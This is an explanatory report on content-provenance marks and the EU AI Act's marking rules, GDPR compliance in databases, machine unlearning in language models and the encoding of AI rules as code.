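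Nikon had described the feature as a beta version, and the flaw is weak evidence about other cameras. But it shows that a trial by an outsider can find faults that a test against the standard would miss. Such a test would have checked the hash and the signature, and both were correct. Finding the flaw required asking how a false picture could get into the camera before the camera signed it.

The coalition opened a conformance programme in June 2025. Manufacturers must show that a product follows the specification and meets security requirements before they can obtain certificates under the coalition's official trust list. The programme also grades how well a product protects its signing key, and Google announced in September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones had reached the highest grade then defined. Better key protection alone would not have stopped the Z6 III from signing the pug image, because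 Horshack did not need to steal the key.

Some critics think the problems lie in the standard itself, not only in individual products. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed both the specifications and an implementation in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, and concluded that the specifications fall short. Krawetz has criticised the standard for years, but his co-authors include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, and the Nikon case supports their concern about how much a valid signature leaves unverified.

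Camera makers are still adding provenance features. In May, Canon began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, verifies a picture's history and applies trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). A timestamp from an independent service shows that the picture was signed before the signing certificate expired, so the signature remains usable afterwards.

### What happens on the platforms

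Indicator, an online publication that covers digital deception, tested whether labels on AI-generated content reach users. Its audits are close to end-to-end tests, since they start with a generator and finish with what a user sees. In the first, published in October 2025, its journalists spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own built-in tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

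For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on the same five platforms. All except Instagram had improved. The results also varied with the device used to upload the file.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, then worked out why many labels had gone missing. Companies use two places to record that a picture is AI-generated. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA manifest, while Meta uses an older, unsigned photo-description field that IPTC defined. The manifest and the field use the same vocabulary, but most platforms check only one of them.

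| Platform | Reads the C2PA manifest | Reads the IPTC field | Labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | OpenAI's, but not Google's | Yes | 67% |
| YouTube | At least OpenAI's | No | About 50% |
| TikTok | Not reported | No | About a third |
| Instagram | No | Yes | 15 of 105 images |

The two best scores probably come from this mismatch. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI and Meta but not Google, whose manifests are more complex and follow a different version of the specification. Each platform could read two of the three generators, which is 67% if the files were split about evenly. The generators are independent implementations, the kind of evidence the IETF asks for, yet neither platform could read all three.

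IPTC recommends that every generator write to both places. This takes little effort and would help immediately, though a mark in the older field is unsigned and anyone can add or delete it. A platform that reads the field may still not label the image. Instagram reads the field that Meta's generator fills in, but labelled only 14% of the images.

Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in the coalition, conceded after the first audit that display was inconsistent. He said many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Indicator's headline figures cover only missed labels, so they don't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs.

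Outside the big platforms, manifests are rare. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawl of mostly news websites that examined 6,845 images up to July 2026. Only 15 (0.22%) carried a manifest, and 13 of those were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had been changed after signing, usually because a delivery network compressed the image again. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI signed six, more than any other signer, and no camera maker signed any.

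The crawl cannot show whether the other 6,830 images lost a manifest or never had one. Either way, a reader has no manifest to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", and on the open web it is nearly always absent.

### Privacy and the meaning of a missing mark

The World Privacy Forum found that manifests may contain personal information such as exact coordinates, times, device models and details about the creator. A viewer usually sees a short label, but every system that handles the file can read the rest unless someone has redacted it. An election specialist who tested the technology on an observation mission warned that wider use would increase the risk of persecution, because the data can identify a particular phone and its owner.

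The coalition's own study of possible harms covers several of these dangers, including governments that issue signing certificates to citizens and use them to pursue journalists. The coalition's main answer is that the system is opt-in and lets users remove certain assertions, but it acknowledges in the same study that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. In January 2024 the coalition also removed personal identity from the core specification. A separate working group, founded a month later, now defines how creators can attach their names if they want to. Microsoft has released an open-source prototype that lets people sign a file without revealing who they are.

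These protections depend on people's freedom to leave the mark out. The World Privacy Forum found that C2PA's design treats a missing or removed manifest as a break in the chain, which can count against the content. If editors, courts and platforms start doubting any picture without a manifest, a witness who removes the manifest for safety will be less likely to be believed.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

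Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

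Each method described above falls short on at least one of these four qualities. A signed manifest is interoperable because anyone can read it, but it is not robust. Watermarks are more robust, but only their owners can read them. Microsoft researchers reached a similar view in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), which evaluated manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), they warned that no single technology can reliably separate AI-generated media from authentic media and that relying on one risks misleading the public.

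The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to explain how providers could meet the duty. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, after drafts in December and March. They concluded that no single marking technique met all four requirements. The Code therefore commits signatories to marking most content that might circulate online with at least two layers. The first is digitally signed and, where possible, timestamped metadata, and the second is an invisible watermark that should remain if someone strips the metadata. Fingerprints and logs are optional. IPTC (2026) notes that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the description of the metadata layer, although the Code does not name it.

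Meta's practice in March would not have been enough under the Code, because the field it used carries no signature. Meta has since signed the Code's section for providers, as have Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them for that section. Signing is voluntary, but because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the Code adequate, signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) stresses that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

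Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so one layer of marking is enough for text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) puts the threshold at 200 tokens (words or parts of words), below which no watermark is needed. A simplified watermark shows why length matters. Before each word, the generator secretly divides its vocabulary in half and favours one half, so that 70% of its words come from that half, against 50% in human writing. A 200-word passage would then contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100, more than five standard deviations above chance. A 25-word passage would contain 17 or 18 instead of 12 or 13, and a few in every hundred human passages would score as high.

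Providers must also let others detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if a single user sends an excessive number of requests, but regulators, journalists, researchers and fact-checkers always have free access.

Providers of generators on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that this delay covered only the marking duty. Since August, deployers have had to disclose when they publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers that fail to mark content can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

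The Commission tested one part of the scheme, an EU icon for labelling AI content, with members of the public in several member states. Versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand. Consultation changed other parts. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft gave no privacy guidance for signed metadata, and the final version encourages signatories to keep sensitive information out of it.

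### What the Code leaves open

凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported on 2 December, the day the grace period ended, that common EU standards for marking and detailed rules for interoperable detection were still being prepared.

The gap is widest for watermarks. Someone who finds the picture of the flooded station without its manifest would have to try each provider's detector in turn, and the Code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make this unnecessary. They can route queries through a common interface, embed a public "signpost" that names the right detector, or run a shared detector together. They can also use another method if it works as well. Each of the three named options has a drawback. A common interface could send a private picture to many companies. Anyone who can read a public signpost may also learn to forge or erase it. A shared detector puts the providers'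 watermarking secrets in one place.

More detectors also mean more false alarms. If a platform checks 100 million genuine pictures a day with a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will label 10,000 of them as artificial. With 20 such detectors, the number could approach 200,000. Providers must make their marks robust to ordinary processing such as screenshots, but "robust" and "reliable" can be tested only once someone sets the permitted error rates and lists the changes a mark must survive.

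The boundary between editing and manipulation is also uncertain. Removing a blemish or adjusting colour seems exempt, while adding a person to a scene clearly is not. An enlargement tool that invents plausible detail falls in between. DLA Piper observed that the Code does not define the boundary precisely, and expected the answer to depend on the facts of each case even after the Commission issued its guidelines on Article 50. The guidelines appeared four days later.

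The most important gap concerns social networks. Signatories to the Code must keep existing metadata when a picture passes through their AI systems, and their terms must forbid users to remove marks. Social networks have no equivalent duty under Article 50, and the Code only encourages them to preserve marks. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) asks who is liable if a bad actor strips a well-made mark from a deepfake and spreads it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it is unclear how this duty applies to a missing mark. Indicator had already shown in October 2025 that labels mostly disappeared on social networks. The drafters therefore had evidence of the problem, but Article 50 places the marking duty on providers, and a code of practice cannot extend the law.

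For the same reason, the Code does not bind developers who release a model without a finished product. The first draft would have committed them to marking at the model level, but the final version only encourages it. A user of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be able to delete the marking step before generating anything.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act regulates platforms as well as AI generators. Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also takes effect. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of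 new cameras and phones sold in the state must give users the option to embed such data. A platform subject to these rules could not knowingly drop the flooded station's manifest at upload.

China's labelling measures and an accompanying mandatory national standard have been in force since 1 September 2025. Providers must attach a visible label to many kinds of AI-generated content and write a hidden one into a metadata field that the standard specifies. This removes the mismatch that IPTC found between Meta's field and everyone else's. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If it is missing, they label the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it to be, and as suspected AI-generated when there is no declaration but the platform detects traces of AI. The standard lets each provider decide whether to protect the hidden label against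 forgery, so the label a platform finds in the specified field can still be false.

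## Building data systems that obey the GDPR

The GDPR's duties mostly concern data on a company's own servers. A customer who asks a shop to delete her address cannot look inside its database to see whether the address has gone, whereas anyone who receives a picture can look for a mark in it. Soon after the law took effect in May 2018, computer scientists began altering ordinary databases to find out what compliance would involve.

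### Six features for Redis

Shah, Banakar and colleagues modified Redis, a popular open-source database, for their 2019 paper *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems*. Redis stores each item under a name, or key, such as `customer:4711:phone`, and returns the item when a program looks up that key. It is very fast because it keeps the data in memory.

The team, which included a legal scholar, judged that 31 of the GDPR's 99 articles bear directly on storage, and derived six features from those articles.

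| Feature | What the database must do | Main GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Timely deletion | Remove data when their purpose ends or the person asks | 5, 17 |
| Monitoring and logging | Record every operation on the data | 30, 33, 34 |
| Metadata indexing | Find data by attributes such as the person or the purpose | 5, 15, 20, 21 |
| Access control | Limit who can read what, and for how long | 25, 32 |
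| Encryption | Protect data on disk and on the network | 25, 32 |
| Control of location | Know and choose where the data physically are | 46 |

Redis already had some of these, and adding the rest took only about 120 lines of code and configuration. The changes slowed Redis, mostly because of logging. Redis can keep a file on disk that lists every command that changed the data, which it uses to recover from a crash. The team extended this file to cover reads, so every read also caused a write. When Redis waited for each entry to reach the disk, its throughput (requests handled per second) fell to about 5% of the original. When it wrote the entries once a second, throughput was about 30% of the original, but a crash could destroy the last second of the log.

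No article of the GDPR explicitly requires a log of every read. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, including purposes, categories of data and recipients. The team reasoned that a company has to be able to prove its compliance and report a breach within 72 hours, so it needs to know whose records an intruder saw. This reading is defensible, but a company could read the articles less strictly, and the 5% figure comes from the strictest reading.

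Shah and colleagues therefore described compliance as a spectrum. A system with real-time compliance finishes each GDPR task immediately, while one with eventual compliance finishes it later. A system is fully compliant if it has all the features built in, and partially compliant if it relies on outside software or company policy for some of them. They used the term "strict compliance" only for systems that are both real-time and fully compliant.

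### Three hours or less than a second

A program can give a Redis key an expiry time, which suits the GDPR's rule that companies must not keep personal data longer than necessary. However, Redis may delete the key some time after it expires. It deletes an expired key when a program asks for it. Otherwise, every 100 milliseconds, it picks 20 random keys from those with an expiry time and deletes any that have expired. If at least five had expired, it immediately picks another 20. This procedure stops expired keys from filling the memory, but it does not guarantee when any particular key will be deleted.

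The team filled Redis with up to 128,000 keys and set a fifth of them to expire after five minutes. Once those keys expired, a sample of 20 would contain four of them on average, and Redis repeats the sampling immediately only if it finds at least five. At 200 keys a second, Redis takes 640 seconds to sample 128,000 keys, so an expired key stays in the database for about 11 minutes on average.

The last expired key takes much longer to delete. Because Redis picks at random, it keeps drawing keys that have not expired, and about 37% of the expired ones are still in memory after 11 minutes. After another 11 minutes, 37% of those remain. Getting from 25,000 expired keys down to one takes about ten such periods, or nearly two hours. This simple estimate was too low, as the team measured 10,728 seconds, or nearly three hours. The measured time also roughly doubled whenever the database doubled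 in size, as the estimate predicts.

The team then changed Redis to check every key with an expiry time. The modified version removed all expired keys in less than a second, even with a million keys in the database. In a later test, this change reduced throughput by about 20%.

Deleted data also remained on disk, in the log file, until Redis next rewrote the file. The team suggested rewriting it every hour. A rewritten file contains only what Redis needs to rebuild the current data, so a company that also used the file as its audit trail would have to copy the trail elsewhere before each rewrite, leaving out the deleted values.

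Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", but an engineer cannot tell from that phrase whether taking three hours is lawful. Google told its cloud customers that a full deletion could take up to 180 days, and Shah and colleagues left open whether that complied. Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure* explains that an organisation has a month to respond to a request, and two more if the case is complex. This deadline is for the response, so it does not settle when the last copy must be deleted.

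The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. For its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations. They found inconsistent practice on back-ups and suggested that the board might issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for back-ups, an ambiguity the Redis experiment had exposed more than six years earlier.

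### What each record has to carry

A largely overlapping team then tested three databases. Shastri, Banakar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems*, concluded that each piece of personal data needs up to seven attributes of its own. Their example is a phone number:

```
ph-1x4b; 123-456-7890;
PUR=ads,2fa; TTL=7776000; USR=neo; SRC=first-party;
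OBJ=none; DEC=none; SHR=none
```

The number belongs to a user called neo, who supplied it himself. The company may use it for adverts and two-step login, and must delete it after 7,776,000 seconds, or 90 days. Neo has not objected to any use, and the company has not shared the number or used it in an automated decision.

In the team's default test, 10 bytes of personal data came with 25 bytes of attributes, so the total was 3.5 times the size of the personal data. In PostgreSQL, a conventional database that keeps its data in tables, the total was almost six times the size, because the database also stored indexes for searching the attributes. The ratios would be much lower for larger items, since 25 bytes would add almost nothing to a photograph of a million bytes.

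The team built GDPRbench, an open-source benchmark that simulates a company, its customers, the services that process its data and a regulator. The new security features slowed Redis fivefold and PostgreSQL twofold on ordinary work. A commercial database, unnamed for licensing reasons, became two to three times slower. Preparing all three systems took about two person-months.

On the tasks that the GDPR creates, PostgreSQL was about ten times faster than Redis. A customer who asks for all her data does not know the keys, so Redis had to search the whole database to find them. Its response time grew as the company gained customers, even if each request covered no more data than before. PostgreSQL could use its indexes, but it has to update them whenever the data change. In a separate test, adding two indexes cut its throughput to a third.

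Shastri and colleagues chose a strict reading of the GDPR to find the worst case, and did not try to optimise the results. They warned that passing the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for compliance. In 2019 they had counted metadata indexing among the features Redis fully supported, but in 2020 they listed it as missing.

### A checkpoint in front of the database

*Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (Stavrakakis, Misono and colleagues, 2026) presents GDPRuler, a compliance tool that sits in front of an unmodified key-value store, such as Redis or RocksDB. It checks every request against a policy before forwarding it to the store. GDPRuler runs in a confidential virtual machine, where the processor prevents even the cloud company from reading or altering the memory. Outsiders can also verify which software is running there.

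In the team's example, a customer, Alice, allows an online shop to use her data for recommendations and orders, objects to marketing and analytics, and sets her data to expire after 90 days. GDPRuler stores these purposes as bits. In a simplified version, recommendations are 0001, orders 0010, marketing 0100 and analytics 1000, so Alice's permission is 0011. When the recommendation service requests her preferences, it declares purpose 0001. GDPRuler keeps only the 1s that appear in the same position in both numbers, which gives 0001 again, so it accepts the purpose. It also checks that the data have not expired, that Alice shares them with this service and that she has not objected. If the analytics service makes a request, it declares 1000, which has no 1 in the same position as her permission, so GDPRuler refuses the request and logs it. A regulator can later retrieve the log and detect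 tampering.

GDPRuler can compare purposes but cannot determine what they mean. Stavrakakis and colleagues give the example of "improving user experience" and "product optimization". Someone has to decide whether these are legally one purpose or two before the software can assign the bits. The system also relies on each service to declare its true purpose, and cannot monitor what the service does with the data afterwards. If a consent banner recorded a permission that Alice never gave, GDPRuler would still apply it.

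Its rule for the right to erasure is equally simple: if the person asking owns the data, delete them. But the right has exceptions, such as for data that a company must keep under another law. If Alice asks the shop to delete everything, it may still have to keep her invoices for the tax office. The authorities in the EDPB's survey reported that organisations struggle with these exceptions, and checking who owns the data cannot determine whether one applies.

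The store behind GDPRuler determines how and when expired data is actually deleted. GDPRuler only guarantees that nobody can reach that data through it. The team also left out of scope an attack in which a cloud operator restores an older copy of the database. GDPRuler would not detect the change, which could in principle bring back deleted records.

With one client, GDPRuler reached about 61% of the throughput of an unprotected store. This is much better than the 2019 results, but the studies measured different things, so the difference may not reflect an improvement.

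| Study | System | Features in use | Throughput left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Redis | Full log, written to disk at once | About 5% |
| Shah and colleagues | Redis | Full log, written once a second | About 30% |
| Shah and colleagues | Redis | Encryption only | About a third |
| Shastri and colleagues | Redis | Log written once a second, encryption, prompt expiry | About 20% |
| Shastri and colleagues | PostgreSQL | The same | About 50% |
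| Stavrakakis and colleagues | Redis or RocksDB behind GDPRuler | Policy checks, encryption, confidential virtual machine, no logging | About 61% |

The percentages come from different set-ups, so they do not show a trend. The 61% result excludes logging, the feature that slowed systems most in the earlier studies. Measured separately, logging added less than 2% overhead because GDPRuler queues log entries and writes them in batches. This batching is closer to the once-a-second option of 2019 than to the strict one. Encryption alone cut Redis to a third of its speed in 2019 but slowed it by only about 10% a year later. In the 2019 set-up, the encryption software had reduced the available network bandwidth from 44 to 4.9 gigabits per second.

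The result also changed with the load. With 16 clients, RocksDB ran at about half its normal speed behind GDPRuler. Redis ran faster behind GDPRuler than alone, at 86,100 operations a second against 57,900, because GDPRuler used a faster type of connection.

### When the data are inside a model

In all of these systems, software can find the records that hold a person's data. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little for each passage of text. No particular group of weights holds one person's address, but the model may still be able to reproduce it.

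The GDPR covers a model only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says authorities must judge this case by case. A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, and of obtaining them through ordinary queries, is insignificant, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a model was trained unlawfully, authorities might order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

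### Retraining and its substitutes

Suppose a dentist, Anna Berg, asks a developer to delete a newspaper article about her, and the developer agrees. The developer can remove the article from its training data and train a new model on the rest. Because the new model was not trained on the article, nobody needs to test whether the article's influence has been removed. Retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive.

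Researchers use the retrained model as the standard for anything cheaper. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to remove. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires that the altered model have the same probability distribution as a model trained on *D* without *F*. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In one common version, for any set *S* of possible models,

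P(altered model is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and 10% of retrained models would name Berg's home town, then between about 9% and 11% of altered models may do so.

SISA can reduce the computation needed for exact retraining by dividing the data into separate shards, training a smaller model on each and combining the models' outputs. If Berg's article is in one of 20 shards, the developer retrains only that shard's model. This reduction shrinks as requests accumulate, and 20 requests at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider the method rarely practical for modern language models. It needs much more storage and a special training process from the start, so it cannot help with a model that already exists.

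Most research therefore tries to alter the finished model. The simplest method reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. This is unstable and often damages unrelated abilities. Later methods limit the damage by also training on text the model should retain, or by changing only a small part of the weights. Some developers leave the model unchanged and filter its answers.

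### Measuring what a model has forgotten

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the questions, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They check whether the model still does well on everything else, and whether its answers about the removed authors resemble those of a model that was never trained on them. To measure the resemblance, they compare the probability each model gives the correct answer to a question with the probabilities it gives wrong ones, then test statistically whether the two models differ.

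Lizzo and Heck compared several methods on TOFU. Most of the older methods failed the forgetting test at every size. Negative preference optimisation passed, but the model lost much of its general ability as the number of authors to forget grew. UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck developed themselves, performed best. The test is easier to pass when the deleted set is small, because a real difference may not show up with so few questions.

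The survey mistakenly describes the forgetting test as a comparison with the "original model". A model that had forgotten nothing would then get the best score, so the comparison only makes sense against the retrained model.

Many studies count a low score on questions about the deleted text as success, without comparing the model to one retrained without that text. A model that refuses every question about Anna Berg gets a perfect result on such a test, even though a retrained model might still have learned from her practice's website that she is a dentist. The refusals also suggest that someone asked for a deletion.

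Such successes are often fragile. Rephrasing a question, training the model a little further, or storing its weights at lower precision can bring the information back. Lizzo and Heck report that forgetting in one language generally does not carry over to others, so an address that a model no longer gives in English may still appear in Swedish. They find "little consensus" on how to implement the right to be forgotten in language models, or even on whether it requires a formal guarantee or only that the model can no longer reproduce the data.

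### A dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that part of this confusion comes from researchers overusing the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for making a model resemble one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would use other terms, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for training a model to avoid a topic, changing what it states about a fact or filtering its answers. These methods can be useful, but none removes the influence of the data.

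In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to "unlearn" it. If the model can no longer repeat the original solutions but still solves new problems better because of them, the influence remains. A benchmark that tests only whether the model can repeat the original solutions would miss this.

Yoon and colleagues accept that for many products it is enough if users cannot get the information out, but they point out that it may reappear under a differently worded question or after further training. To the objection that nobody can retrain the largest models just for comparison, they reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller model or a version saved before the data entered training, and say so. They also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided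 that its qualifiers are tied to explicit guarantees.

The argument matters for the GDPR because a company could report that it had "unlearned" a person when it had only added a filter. But the researchers' stricter definition does not match the regulators' test either. A retrained model might still reveal Berg's address because it appears in another document, so it would pass the researchers' test and fail the EDPB's. The article might also have slightly influenced a model's style without leaving any fact about her that someone could extract. That model would fail a strict version of the researchers' test, yet the EDPB might treat it as anonymous. Developers can build a prototype to meet either standard, but they first need to know which one the law requires.

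### Evidence that a deletion took place

Even when a deletion succeeds, Berg has only the developer's word for it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that developers should also be able to produce evidence of the deletion, a new criterion they call auditability. They compared eleven unlearning methods on auditability and on how well each one forgot the data, kept the model's other abilities, and hid from outsiders which data someone had asked to delete. No method did well on all four criteria.

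Their evidence is a comparison between the original and the altered model. For each word of Berg's article, the developer computes how much less likely the word is under the altered model than under the original, then averages the results. If the averages are clearly higher for deleted texts than for retained texts, the developer can show that the deletion had an effect. Some methods produce no clear difference, so the team added a training step, GapWiden, to create one. At the team's setting, each word of a deleted text should be, on average, about 400 times less likely under the altered model than under the original.

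This makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect, because assigning such a low probability to a plausible sentence reveals tampering. A second step, GapVeil, therefore uses the original model to write every answer and the altered one only as a detector. If a draft contains words to which the altered model assigns a far lower probability than the original does, GapVeil rejects the draft and has the original model write another without them.

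On TOFU, the combination brought the average scores for all four criteria above 0.9 out of 1. It worked less well on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, where the average score for retained knowledge of news fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the texts to forget and to keep overlapped and the detector blocked harmless answers.

The design's basic weakness as a way to meet the right to erasure is that the original model, which learned from Berg's article, still runs on the developer's servers and writes every answer. The EDPB's test includes any means the developer itself is reasonably likely to use, so it is hard to see how keeping that model could count as erasing her data. Berg cannot check the evidence either, because only the developer has both models. A regulator would need access to both, and would have to check that the developer had not chosen a convenient original.

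Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method for models whose weights anyone can download. Someone with the weights could exploit the artificial gap to work out which data people had asked to delete.

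## Turning AI rules into checks a computer can run

GDPRuler can enforce a customer's permissions because someone has already translated them into bits. Rules about AI need the same translation before software can apply them. One way is to write the rule's logic as a program that takes the facts of a case and returns the legal result. This suits rules that sort cases, such as those on who qualifies for a benefit. The other way is to measure an AI system and compare its score with what the rule requires, which suits rules about how well a system performs.

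### Rules as code

In early 2018 a New Zealand government team spent three weeks on a trial called Better Rules. Policy staff, legislative drafters and software developers reworked parts of two laws, one on property-tax rebates for low-income people and one on paid holidays. They agreed on the concepts first, drew the decisions as flow charts, and then wrote the rules in plain English and in code. They concluded that programmers can turn a law into working code, but that this is difficult if its drafters did not have code in mind.

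New Zealand's holiday law gives employees at least four weeks of paid leave a year, but payroll software deducts leave in days or hours, and the law has no formula for converting weeks into those units when someone's shifts keep changing. Anyone who turns the law into a flow chart has to supply one. Employers, including public hospitals, have owed large sums in back pay because their payroll systems miscalculated leave under the law.

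Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, designed a programming language called Catala for translating statutes into code. Statutes often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others, and in most programming languages the coder has to rearrange them into one long chain of conditions. In Catala, each exception stays next to the article it comes from, and the program determines which one applies. If two exceptions conflict and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of picking one. A lawyer and a programmer usually write the code together.

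Denis Merigoux and the other designers of the Catala language tried it on French family benefits and found a bug in the official calculator. A later Catala version of the housing benefit rules revealed choices in the official software that the legal texts do not settle. In effect, the researchers applied the IETF's old requirement of two independent implementations to a statute. Benefits law suits this method because it consists largely of amounts, dates and thresholds, but the AI Act contains few of these.

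### The high-risk test as a program

Article 6 of the AI Act has the structure that Catala's designers had in mind. Systems on the Annex III list are high-risk unless one of four exceptions applies, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Leaving aside the bans and the exemptions for uses such as research, the procedure fits in a few lines, and the program stops at the first line that applies.

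```
1  Not an AI system                           -> outside the Act
2  A regulated product, or a safety component
   of one, that needs an outside check        -> HIGH-RISK
3  Intended purpose not on Annex III          -> not high-risk
4  Profiles people                            -> HIGH-RISK
5  Only does a narrow procedural task, or
   improves work a person has finished, or
   detects deviations from past decisions, or
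   prepares for an assessment                 -> not high-risk
6  Anything else                              -> HIGH-RISK
```

The program has to check the override for profiling before the exceptions, although the Act lists it after them. If a coder followed the order of the text, the program could wrongly exempt a profiling tool at line 5.

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and scores how well each applicant would do the job. It is an AI system, so line 1 does not apply, and it is not a regulated product. Recruitment, including the analysis and filtering of applications, is on Annex III, so the program continues to line 4. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work. The score fits that definition, so the tool is high-risk. The firm may argue that its scores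 only help a recruiter prepare to make a decision, but the program never reaches the exception for preparatory tasks.

A simpler tool copies names, degrees and job dates from CVs into a table. It doesn't evaluate anyone, so line 4 does not apply. At line 5 it qualifies as a narrow procedural task, since the Act's preamble gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example. The tool is so not high-risk, but the firm must document why.

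Now suppose the firm adds a column with each applicant's estimated years of *relevant* experience, and recruiters sort the table by it. The result depends on how the coder interprets several phrases.

| Line | What the coder has to decide | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is a scoring formula with fixed weights AI? | No, it is ordinary software | Yes, if the weights came from past hiring data |
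| 3 | Does a tool that formats CVs "analyse" applications? | No, so the check ends here | Yes, so the check continues |
| 4 | Does estimating relevant experience evaluate a person? | No, it reads facts from a CV | Yes, it judges how suitable the person is |
| 5 | Is a column that recruiters sort by mere preparation? | Yes, a person still decides | No, the order decides who gets read |
| 5 | Is it enough to meet one of the four conditions? | Yes | No, the tool must also pose no significant risk |

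The tool is not high-risk if the first reading is used in every row, but switching only line 4 to its second reading makes it high-risk. Two careful programmers could therefore reach opposite results without either making a coding error. Line 3 is also weak because its input is the purpose that the provider itself declares.

In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification, with examples from many sectors. Freshfields, in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), describes them as the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules, but notes that they do not change the law. A coder could use each example as a test case and correct the program if it misclassifies one.

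### 106 systems and 42 question marks

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, carried out a similar procedure by hand while the Act was still under negotiation. For appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), its staff took 106 systems from a public library of business uses and sorted them with a method they had worked out with partner companies.

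| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Not high-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems would have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases were concentrated in certain departments. Seven of the ten tools for accounting and finance were unclear, while nine of the ten for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were not.

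A single sentence can change whether a system counts as high-risk. An energy organisation used software to detect cyberattacks on its network. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, the software was a high-risk component of critical infrastructure. In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a sentence in the preamble that excluded components used solely for cybersecurity. Under that version, the software was not high-risk.

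appliedAI also found that companies could not tell what counted as a "safety component". Predictive maintenance software, for example, is often not part of the machine it monitors. Legislators narrowed this definition in the 2026 amendment, more than three years after the study had flagged the term. A desk exercise with public descriptions had been enough to find the problem, but the negotiators still adopted a definition that companies could not apply.

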